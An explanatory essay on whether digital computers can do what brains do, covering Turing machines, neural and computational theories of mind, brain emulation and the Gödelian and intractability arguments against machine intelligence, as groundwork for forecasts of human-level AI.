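# Whether digital computers can match natural intelligence, and what evolution implies about when they will

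## What the two questions are and how they join

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence draw on two older questions. The first, from logic and the philosophy of mind, is whether a digital computer can do what a brain does. The second, from biology, is what the evolution of brains shows about how hard intelligence is to produce. A simple argument connects them, though people dispute every step of it. Evolution produced brains without foresight, so if a computer can do what a brain does, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too. The biological record may then give some idea of when.

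Human-level AI here means a system that matches people in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder than beating them at chess or holding a short conversation. A forecast of when it will arrive, which forecasters call a timeline, is usually a probability distribution, for instance a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by a later one. It can also include some probability that human-level AI never arrives.

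### Computation and the digital computer

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that requires no ingenuity, like the school method for long multiplication. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave this informal idea an exact form, now known as the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the machine as having an endless tape of cells that can hold symbols from a finite alphabet, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies the machine's action (write, erase, or move one cell left or right) and its next state.

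Such a table needs only two lines to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the machine reads a stroke, it moves right and stays in the same state. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Computation in this sense means changing discrete symbols according to rules, and a machine that does long division or runs a weather model differs from this one only in having a longer table and a longer tape.

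Turing argued that some machine of this type can replicate any procedure on symbols that a person could carry out by rote, and almost everyone since has agreed. He also proved that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can mimic all the others. This is possible because any machine's table can be written as a finite string of symbols on the universal machine's tape. The universal machine's own table then amounts to "look up what the first machine would do next, and do that". A modern digital computer is the physical counterpart of a universal Turing machine, with the one large difference that its memory is finite.

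*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes how real machines achieve this. A store holds both the data and the instructions, an executive unit carries out single operations, and a control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. One typical instruction adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302. Another jumps to a different instruction if a certain position contains a zero, which lets a short program repeat until some condition holds. The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits (about 20 kilobytes).

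Universality means that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states according to a table. It leaves open whether a brain is enough like such a machine for the result to apply. Turing thought that the nervous system was certainly not such a machine, though he did not expect the difference to show in conversation. Universality also doesn't settle whether anyone could afford a computer big and fast enough.

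Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a rate, so a computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Running a program that keeps pace with a person requires a high enough rate, while finding or training that program requires a large enough total, which a slow computer can reach by running longer. A year has about 30 million seconds, so confusing the two units can easily cause an error of seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million).

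### Natural selection as a kind of search

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants become more common over generations because they help their carriers leave more offspring. Mutation and the mixing of genes supply the variants, most of which are useless or harmful. Selection does not aim at intelligence or anything else, so larger brains spread only when their immediate benefits to reproduction outweigh their drawbacks.

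Writers on AI describe evolution as a search because it resembles one from the outside. It generates many candidates, keeps some, and has produced a human brain at least once. The word is harmless as long as it isn't taken to mean that someone is doing the searching. Turing made the comparison in 1950 and noted one of its limits, which is that evolution, unlike a systematic search, has no way to keep track of the genetic combinations it has already tried.

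### Where the comparison of brains and computers came from

The idea that brains compute is slightly older than the electronic computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not. They assumed that it fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections (its threshold) are active within a short interval, unless any inhibitory connection is active. On those assumptions, a neuron behaves like a statement in logic. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs fired ("and"). With a threshold of one, it fires if either input did ("or"). An inhibitory connection supplies "not".

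Their worked example is an illusion. Touch the skin briefly with something cold and the person feels heat; hold it there longer and the person feels only cold. Write N1 for the skin's heat receptor, N2 for its cold receptor, and N3 and N4 for the neurons whose firing goes with the sensations of heat and cold. With time t in steps of one synaptic delay, the rules are:

- N3(t) = N1(t−1) or [N2(t−3) and not N2(t−2)]
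- N4(t) = N2(t−2) and N2(t−1)

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped. The cold neuron fires only after two cold signals in a row. McCulloch and Pitts gave a general method for turning such rules into a wiring diagram, and they stated that a net with a tape attached can compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. Without the tape, the nets are weaker. They are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, as The Brains Blog's *The Computational Theory of Cognition* points out. Real neurons change with use, and McCulloch and Pitts dealt with learning by substituting an imaginary net of unchanging neurons that gives the same results. They did not consider this formal equivalence an explanation of what happens in living tissue, a caveat that later retellings tend to omit.

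Ideas about the brain soon influenced computer design as well. The mathematician John von Neumann used their notation for neurons to draw digital circuits in his 1945 design for an electronic computer, according to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022). Computers therefore resemble brains partly because von Neumann drew on a model of the brain when he designed one.

Turing's 1950 paper moved the discussion from nerve cells to behaviour. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth answering, so he replaced it with a question about a game. In the game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether some digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play the machine's part well.

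Von Neumann spent his last months on lectures comparing computers and brains, which were published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) collects his estimates. He estimated that the brain had about 10^10 neurons, while a computer of the day had 10^4 components. A neuron took about 5 milliseconds to act, and an electronic component took a thousandth of a millisecond. Neurons also used far less energy and were far less exact, with a precision of only about 1 percent. If every component worked at once, the brain would produce 2 × 10^12 elementary events per second and the computer 10^10, because the brain's much larger number of parts more than made up for their slowness. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must work massively in parallel, with an architecture unlike that of the computers he had helped to design. He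 still regarded the nervous system as a universal computing machine, and its pulses as at first sight digital.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the comparison into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. In *Minds and machines*, first published in 1960, Putnam (1975) argued that the traditional puzzles about mind and body arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure. He later suggested that mental states are functional states, meaning that a state is pain because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects, whatever material carries the pattern. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) supported this with the example of the octopus. An octopus surely feels pain, but its brain evolved separately from that of a mammal, so it would be surprising if the same physical and chemical state occurred in both whenever the animal was hurt. He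 thought it much more likely that they shared a functional organisation. If he was right, a mind could in principle be made of something other than nerve tissue.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Putnam's example was a feeling, which raises the issue of consciousness rather than intelligence. For forecasting purposes, intelligence is what a system can do, such as solving problems, learning skills and carrying out plans. A system is conscious if it has any experience, meaning there is something it feels like to be that system. Only intelligence bears directly on timelines, because human-level AI is defined only in terms of cognitive tasks.

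The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who applied this standard consistently would have to doubt the minds of other people too. He granted that consciousness held mysteries, but he did not think anyone had to solve them before finding out how well a machine could play his imitation game. His view seems right for forecasting, whatever its merits as philosophy, because someone can believe that no computer will ever feel anything and still expect human-level AI within ten years, or believe that a suitable program would be conscious and expect nobody to write it for centuries.

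Consciousness would affect the date when digital computers match natural intelligence only if some cognitive task required it and computers could not be conscious, since they then could not do that task. But this would be a claim about ability, and anyone defending it would have to name the task.

### Five questions between nature and a date

The inference from brains and their evolution to a year on the calendar passes through five questions.

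1. Can a digital computer do what a brain does?
2. How much computing does that take? The answer is partly a rate, in FLOP/s, and partly an amount of memory.
3. How hard was intelligence for evolution to find? That human brains exist proves that evolution could reach them, which is a long way from proving that it usually would.
4. How do engineers compare with evolution as searchers? They can plan and copy, but they have had decades where evolution had hundreds of millions of years.
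5. What date follows, given how fast computing grows cheaper and methods improve?

Turing's paper runs through nearly the whole chain in a few pages, with numbers, which makes it a good place to see what each answer does to the date. He believed that a digital computer could do the job. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, but he thought that only a small part served the higher kinds of thinking and that 10^9 would do for his game. Speed did not worry him, since the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10^9 digits, provided they never threw anything away. His forecast was also about fifty years: by the end of the century an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent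 chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. (That is a far easier target than human-level AI.)

Suppose Turing was wrong only about the amount of storage, and the game needed 10^10 digits, the bottom of the range for the whole brain. The same sixty people would need more than 450 years. At 10^15 digits, they would need about 46 million years. Turing wanted a quicker method in any case, and he proposed writing a simple "child" program and teaching it. An experimenter would try out variants and judge them, taking the place of natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often guess its cause and look for a remedy. But if good child programs are extremely rare, or if experimenters guess badly, the search could take more than fifty years however much storage they have. And if the answer to the opening question is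 no, digital computers will never match natural intelligence, however many people program them, and any predicted date would have to be for some other kind of machine.

This picture fits what had happened by 2000 rather well. Ordinary desktop computers had reached about 10^9 binary digits of working memory, but no one had yet found a program that could play the game at the level he had predicted.

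The first question limits forecasts more strictly than the second. If digital computers cannot match natural intelligence, digital human-level AI will never arrive. A forecaster who puts the chance that they can at 90 percent must therefore put the chance of such AI arriving by any given date at 90 percent or less, however cheap computing becomes. If intelligence was very hard to evolve, that delays only developers who must repeat something like evolution's search. Whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, would copy a brain that has already evolved, so its date depends far more on scanning and computing power than on how lucky evolution was.

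## The claim that a digital computer can do what a brain does

People who argue over whether the brain is a computer often run four claims together:

- Modelling: computer models help scientists to understand the brain.
- Simulation: a digital computer can run a program whose states track those of a brain to a stated accuracy.
- Matching: a digital computer can achieve what a brain achieves, by whatever method works.
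- Identity: the brain is itself a computing system.

A computer can model and simulate a system even if the system itself is not computing anything. Meteorologists learn from computer models of storms and simulate real storms well enough to issue warnings, yet hardly anyone thinks that a storm is computing something. A computer can also match a person's ability without simulating their brain. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016, and its developers had not simulated his brain.

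Human-level AI requires either simulation or matching. A good enough simulation of a competent person's brain could do the tasks that person does, and so could a program that worked quite differently from a brain. Modelling is too weak to help, since scientists also model livers and traffic. Identity would help if the brain carries out a computation of Turing's sort, because a universal machine with enough memory could then carry out the same one, but AI doesn't depend on this. A critic who shows that brains do not compute has removed one reason for expecting AI, but still has to explain why simulation and matching would fail.

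A program's success does not prove that people think the same way, though enthusiasts sometimes treat it as proof. Colombo and Piccinini (2023) point out in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that even if Turing machines can mimic reasoning, it does not follow that human reasoning is mechanical in the way a Turing machine is. The claim that human reasoning is mechanical in this way is much stronger, and they doubt that Turing was making it in 1936.

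A forecaster should therefore combine the chances of both routes, simulation and matching. Someone who gives simulation a 70 percent chance of being possible, and matching a 50 percent chance if simulation is impossible, should put the chance that digital computers can do what a brain does at 85 percent, which is 70 percent plus half of the remaining 30.

### What it would mean for a brain to compute

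The computational theory of mind applies the identity claim to thinking, and its defenders mean it literally. The word "computer" is misleading here because it suggests a programmable machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most Turing machines have one fixed table of instructions and are not programmable. A brain could therefore compute without being able to run arbitrary software. The theory's defenders disagree about what kind of computing the brain does.

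On the classical version, thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the symbols form a "language of thought", with simple parts that combine into sentences. This explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Classical theorists allow departures from Turing's exact design, including finite memory, many operations at once, and transitions that depend on chance.

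Connectionists start with a model more like nerve tissue, the neural network. Each node computes a weighted sum of its incoming signals and sends out a signal that depends on the total. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones, so what it has learned is spread over many weights and need not be represented by any single symbol. This approach became popular in the 1980s, partly because neural networks work in parallel, as von Neumann had concluded the brain must, given how slow its neurons are.

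Artificial neural networks resemble nerve tissue only loosely. Nodes in most well-known networks put out continuous values, whereas real neurons emit spikes, and the usual training method lets a connection switch between exciting and inhibiting, which a real synapse cannot do. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that connectionists could explain the John-and-Mary pattern only if their networks were implementing a symbol system. Animal memory has provoked a similar dispute. A western scrub jay remembers what kind of food it hid, where and when, and can work out from this which stores have probably spoiled. Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue that combining information this freely requires a memory that can store symbols and fetch any of them on demand. Their critics think that realistic neural networks could manage at least some of the cases without such a memory.

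Whichever side of this dispute is right about brains, a digital computer can run the kind of process that side describes, so the dispute gives no reason to doubt that AI is possible. Programmers routinely run neural networks on ordinary digital computers, and a neural network can in turn implement a symbol system.

The claim that the brain is a computer might also be true but uninformative. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that some pattern of molecular movement in an ordinary wall will match the structure of any program. If such a match is enough for computing, walls compute too, and we learn little about brains by saying that they do. A theory of computing therefore has to explain how a calculator differs from a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) opens with this problem.

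The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answers with the mechanistic account, which defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to rules that don't mention what the states are made of. Molecules in a wall have no such function. Colombo (2026) applies the account to the brain in *Computational Theory of Mind*, saying that if brains compute, one of their biological functions is to manipulate properties of nerve impulses, such as rate or timing, by a step-by-step procedure. Silicon chips organised in the right way could carry out the same procedure on voltages.

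This makes the identity claim a testable claim about nervous systems, and it could turn out to be false. Even if the brain is a computer, it could be an analogue one, and someone would then still have to show that a digital computer could do the same work. Piccinini counts a system as digital if the states it processes are discrete and as analogue if they are continuous.

### Marr's levels and the question of materials

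In 1982 the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Take the visual system's ability to judge how far away an object is from the small difference between the images in the two eyes. At what Marr called the computational level, the description covers only which differences go with which distances, and why that mapping suits the task. The level of representation and algorithm adds how the system encodes the images and what steps lead from them to a distance. The hardware level is the physical detail of the neurons, or of the chip in a robot's head. (Marr's name for the top level is unfortunate, since it leaves out the steps, and to most computer scientists the steps are the computation.)

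Matching requires agreement with the brain only at the computational level, because a robot that judges distances correctly has done the job whatever algorithm it uses. Identity requires some algorithm-level description of the brain to be literally true. Simulation can start from the hardware, and in principle a team could copy a brain neuron by neuron without finding out what its algorithms are. This makes simulation attractive, but it may also take a lot of resources, since people who don't know which details matter have to copy many that don't.

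All of this assumes that the material makes no essential difference. Philosophers call the general idea that the same mental state can occur in systems made of different materials multiple realizability. Putnam thought pain was such a state, occurring in both mammals and octopuses. The idea is less secure than it was. Computational neuroscientists build models around particular properties of neurons, which would not carry over to a creature made of silicon, and Colombo cites recent work by the philosopher Rosa Cao that casts doubt on whether mental states are multiply realizable.

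Human-level AI could be possible even if much of this doubt is justified, because it is defined only by the tasks a system can do. Nothing without nerve cells may be able to feel pain or even hold beliefs, but a computer could still do the tasks. Computers already do some of them. Pocket calculators add and AlphaGo played Go, though these examples don't prove that computers can do every task.

Brains are far more energy-efficient than any artificial computing system yet built, and some researchers suspect that processes that seem purely metabolic also contribute to the brain's computation. If they are right, an accurate simulation will have to include those processes, which will require a more powerful computer.

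### Two Church-Turing theses

Writers who think that computers can obviously do what brains do often appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936. The thesis is Turing's claim about rote procedures, that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle follow to the end with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do this kind of work, and the thesis is about what such a person can calculate.

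The Church-Turing thesis does not bear on brains, because it covers only effective methods, which a person can carry out by following written instructions without any insight. Neurons do not follow written instructions, and mathematicians sometimes rely on insight. Someone can therefore accept the thesis fully and still believe that brains do things no Turing machine could.

The physical Church-Turing thesis, which is later and much stronger than the original thesis, is the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. Brains are physical systems, so if the physical thesis is true, a digital computer with enough memory and time can simulate one. Some versions are even stronger, such as the physicist David Deutsch's, quoted in *Fundamental Physics and Computation*, which requires the simulation to be perfect. The opposite view, which the same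 paper calls the Scarpellini-Penrose thesis, is that nature contains phenomena with more computing power than any Turing machine.

In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, proved part of what is needed to establish the physical thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set out four axioms for what he called discrete deterministic mechanical devices and showed that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them, even one with huge numbers of parts working at once. Parallel processing saves time, but it does not by itself allow a brain to compute anything that a digital computer could not eventually compute.

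Gandy's proof does not cover systems that vary continuously or by chance, and a brain appears to do both. For such systems, the physical thesis is a conjecture about nature, which logic alone cannot prove. The evidence for it is that physicists routinely compute what their laws predict, and that nobody has built a device that calculates something a Turing machine cannot. This seems to be good evidence, but only that a computer could simulate a brain in principle. The simulation could still take longer than the age of the universe, a problem that belongs with the mathematical arguments against machine minds.

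### The objection that brains are analogue

A digital computer moves in steps between separate states, whereas the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly in continuous time. Some critics conclude that a digital computer cannot do what a brain does. A serious version of this objection starts from the fact that there are more real numbers than programs, so for most real numbers, no program can print the digits one by one. A brain that stored such a number as an exact voltage, and could use all its digits, could do things that no Turing machine can.

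Defenders of the computational theory usually reply that a laptop's voltages also vary smoothly, yet we still describe the laptop as moving through discrete steps. That is a fair defence of the identity claim. The accuracy of a simulation, however, depends on how large an error the steps introduce, which we can calculate for a simple neuron.

In a standard simplified model, a steady input drives the neuron's voltage V towards some level while the membrane leaks charge, and the neuron fires when V reaches a threshold. Suppose that the input would eventually raise V by 20 millivolts (mV) above its resting value, that the threshold is 15 mV, and that the membrane's time constant, which sets how quickly V responds, is 20 milliseconds (ms). With t in milliseconds, the equation and its exact solution are:

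- dV/dt = (20 − V)/20
- V(t) = 20(1 − e^(−t/20))

V reaches 15 when e^(−t/20) has fallen to one quarter, so the neuron fires at t = 20 ln 4, or 27.7 ms.

A digital computer can approximate this by repeated arithmetic. With steps of 1 ms, it adds one twentieth of the remaining gap to V at each step. V rises from 0 to 1 mV, then to 1.95, and after 27 steps reaches 14.99 mV, just short of the threshold. The 28th step takes it to 15.24, so the simulated neuron fires at 28 ms, about 0.27 ms late. With steps of 0.1 ms, it fires at the 277th step, or 27.7 ms, within 0.03 ms of the exact time. Ten times as much arithmetic cuts the error to about a tenth. Continuity therefore increases the computation a simulation needs, but the programmer can choose how accurate to make it.

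### Noise, chaos and the typical brain

More accuracy eventually stops being useful because real neurons are noisy. Channels in the membrane open and close at random, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. As the model neuron nears its threshold, V rises by only 0.25 mV per millisecond, so a disturbance of 0.1 mV shifts the spike by about 0.4 ms, which is more than the error from the coarse 1 ms steps.

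Noise also resolves the worry about real numbers with endless digits, because a brain cannot use digits that noise obscures. If a neuron's signals are precise only to about 1 percent, as von Neumann estimated, then seven binary digits, which distinguish 128 levels, can record everything another neuron could read from them. The program should carry more digits internally so that its rounding errors don't accumulate.

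The same noise does prevent a program from predicting which ion channels will open in a particular person's brain at a given moment. The program can only draw random numbers with similar statistics, so its spikes will differ from that person's.

Chaos makes this worse, because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If any error in a network became ten times larger every tenth of a second, measuring the network's starting state a thousand times more accurately would keep a simulation on track for only another 0.3 seconds. If parts of the brain behave like this, a simulation will drift from the original within moments, however fine its steps.

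A simulated brain would not do exactly what the original did, but neither would the original if someone could rewind it by a minute and run it again with slightly different noise. The person would still know how to add. A person's abilities must therefore rest on features of the brain that survive constant small disturbances, since otherwise they would vanish whenever a few molecules moved. A simulation with those features should have the same abilities. It would do the kind of thing the original might have done, which is enough for human-level AI. Similarly, meteorologists' models can produce a typical winter even though they can't predict the weather on a particular day next year.

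This argument applies only to random errors, which brains tolerate because they largely cancel out. A mistaken model makes the same error everywhere and all the time. If a simulation strengthened every synapse slightly too much whenever it learned something, the errors would add up, and the result might resemble a seizure more than normal brain activity.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

To emulate a brain, as the Australian philosopher David Chalmers uses the word, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. This sets the standard at a typical brain. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from the possibility of emulation to the arrival of AI:

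1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

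In the opening premise, "machine" means only a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to laws, which would cover a kidney or a river. The premise does not include the identity claim, so refuting that claim does not refute the premise. Chalmers supports the premise by arguing that every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense. To deny it, one would have to hold that something nonphysical moves the brain's matter. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no one could emulate. This is the safest of the three premises, although he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

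The step from emulation to AI is close to true by definition, because an emulation approximately replicates human patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers stipulates that behaviour is the only measure of intelligence. This sets aside Searle's objection that an emulation might understand nothing, which is reasonable when the question is what a system can do. But "approximate" could be too loose a standard. A program that reproduced a person's walking, sleeping and small talk but could not learn a new job would replicate plenty of behaviour without being human-level AI. If the standard is high enough to exclude such a program, the premise is safe, but nobody can claim to have emulated a brain until the emulation has the hardest abilities too.

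The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that we will be able to emulate the brain "before long". Chalmers supports it mainly by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of any machine's microphysics would emulate the machine. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis applied to the brain. If the thesis is true, emulation is possible in principle, but it doesn't follow that it will be possible before long, because a computer able to track every molecule in a brain may never exist. The premise is plausible on a scale of centuries only if a much coarser simulation is enough, such as one that treats each neuron as a unit with a few dozen variables, and experiments will have to determine whether it is. Emulation also needs a starting state, which the laws of physics don't supply. Someone has to measure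 how a working brain is wired and how strong its connections are, and emulating a typical brain rather than a particular one would only allow those measurements to be less precise.

Chalmers also argues from general progress in biology, where researchers keep understanding and simulating more of the body's machinery, with no limit in sight. This gives some reason to expect brain emulation eventually, but it doesn't show how soon. Chalmers himself was cautious about dates. He had the impression that most neuroscientists thought forecasts like Ray Kurzweil's, which relied on brain emulation to predict human-level AI in 2030, were too optimistic.

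The remaining objection to this premise is that no computer, however large, could emulate a brain. Chalmers considers three critics who are often taken to have shown something like this: the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the physicist Roger Penrose, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem in logic. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require AI to be a computational system. If the brain relies on some physical process that no algorithm can capture, engineers could build a device that uses the same process.

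This reply works well against Dreyfus, even for digital computers. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows explicit symbolic rules, but he could accept that it works more like a neural network, which a digital computer can run. Penrose, however, thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, the AI that Chalmers argues for is still possible, but it will have to run on something other than a digital computer.

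## Mathematical arguments that minds exceed computers

Penrose first argued from logic that no algorithm can reproduce what the brain does, then turned to physics to explain how that could be true. Other critics accept that a program equal to a person could exist, but argue that nobody could find it in a feasible amount of time or obtain the mathematical model it would have to run.

One useful test of such an argument is whether it would also imply that evolution could not have produced intelligent animals, or that a baby could not grow into an intelligent adult. Both have happened, so an argument that rules them out must contain a mistake. Its defender can respond by naming something that evolution and children have and computers lack, but must also give evidence for that difference.

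### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

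Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turns "this is a proof of that formula" into a statement about whole numbers, like "7 divides 91". For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G, now called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

Suppose F proved G. F includes enough arithmetic to check that proof, so it could also prove that the proof exists. But this amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

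Lucas and Penrose apply this to people:

1. Suppose that a program can do all the mathematics that a certain mathematician can do. The statements of arithmetic it would eventually prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the program can never prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do some mathematics that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

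The same reasoning applies to any program, so they conclude that no program equals the mathematician. Adding G to the axioms doesn't close the gap, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

Most critics attack the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional too, as Putnam pointed out in *Minds and machines*. To know that G itself is true, which F cannot prove, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

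Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, say the argument relies on people's ability to intuit the consistency of many formal systems. People can probably do this for simple systems, but Lucas and Penrose need them to do it for the system that captures everything the mathematician could ever prove, and a program for that might run to billions of lines. Experts can be wrong about even short systems. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his few axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

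So a mathematician might be equivalent to some program without being able to tell which one, or without being able to establish that it is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew roughly this conclusion in 1967. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. He thought his theorems implied that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve, and that both could be true.

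Computers can also do what Lucas does. Constructing G from a description of F is mechanical, so a program could print the Gödel sentences of other systems, and each sentence would be true if its system was consistent. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a paper about what incompleteness implies for large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text), accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it works as a finite formal system.

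Real mathematicians also contradict themselves sometimes, and Gödel's theorem puts no limit on an inconsistent system, which in standard logic can prove anything. Penrose replies that these are slips that mathematicians can correct, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But then his argument is about an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and never makes a lasting mistake, and no such person exists. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it.

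A human-level program doesn't have to be consistent in what it asserts either. The computer would follow exact rules for changing symbols, but the program could still guess, make mistakes and revise its conclusions. Turing answered an early version of the objection similarly in 1950, remarking that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they shouldn't be very pleased when a machine gives one.

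### Penrose's appeal to new physics

Embryos grow by physics and chemistry. If a computer could simulate all of physics, it could in principle simulate an embryo growing into a mathematician, so some program would match a mathematician. Penrose recognizes this and denies that computers can simulate all of physics. His argument can therefore succeed only if brains use some physical process that no algorithm can reproduce.

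Ordinary quantum mechanics does not supply one. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute anything they can. Penrose therefore looked to a part of physics that is still unsettled. A quantum system can be in a combination of two states, called a superposition, and when someone measures it they find only one. Penrose proposed that gravity makes the system settle into one state by itself after a time of about

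τ = ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of matter. Heavier superpositions settle sooner. Penrose suggested that the outcome is not computable, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he located the process in microtubules, the protein tubes that help to give cells their shape.

The usual objection is that brains are too warm and wet for superpositions to last, because contact with surrounding molecules destroys them. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds. Neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second to act, so even his longest time is ten billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and got 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, still under a millisecond, though they argued that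 shielding inside the cell could extend it.

Even if superpositions did last long enough, nobody has formulated a non-computable law for how they settle, and no experiment has shown one at work. In standard quantum mechanics the outcomes are random, and a program can imitate them with random numbers, as it can with ion channels. Penrose would also have to explain how the process helps people see that a Gödel sentence is true. Natural selection could have favoured the process only if it helped with everyday problems, since recognising Gödel sentences did not help our ancestors reproduce. Penrose thinks it did help, by making understanding in general possible, but this extends his claim to abilities that Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think are non-computable.

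Some people look for non-computable processes in classical physics instead. Campero and colleagues cite a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that digital computers cannot compute the exact solutions of some differential equations. They add that nobody knows whether brains compute such solutions. This limit on computers seems unlikely to matter, given how noisy neurons are.

### Whether anyone could find the program in time

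A program that exists in principle may still be impossible to find in practice. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. The same computer would finish in about a second if n were 60, so people who test a method only on small cases can wrongly conclude that it will be fast on larger ones.

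The best-known attempt to prove that human-like AI is intractable comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to produce a human-like program by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of n binary digits, and in each situation some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that:

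Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε(n) is a margin that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. So the program has to do slightly better than chance. For example, if only one of two possible behaviours is human-like and the margin is 1/n, a program facing situations of 100 digits needs to be right only 51 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

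Van Rooij and colleagues make other assumptions in Dr. Ingenia's favor. They assume that the data contain no errors, and they allow any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that cognition is computation, which means a suitable program exists, and that this program may run quickly once someone has it.

They nevertheless prove that no method can do the task in a tractable number of steps. Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a player draws examples that each pair a string with a label of 0 or 1. The player knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions.

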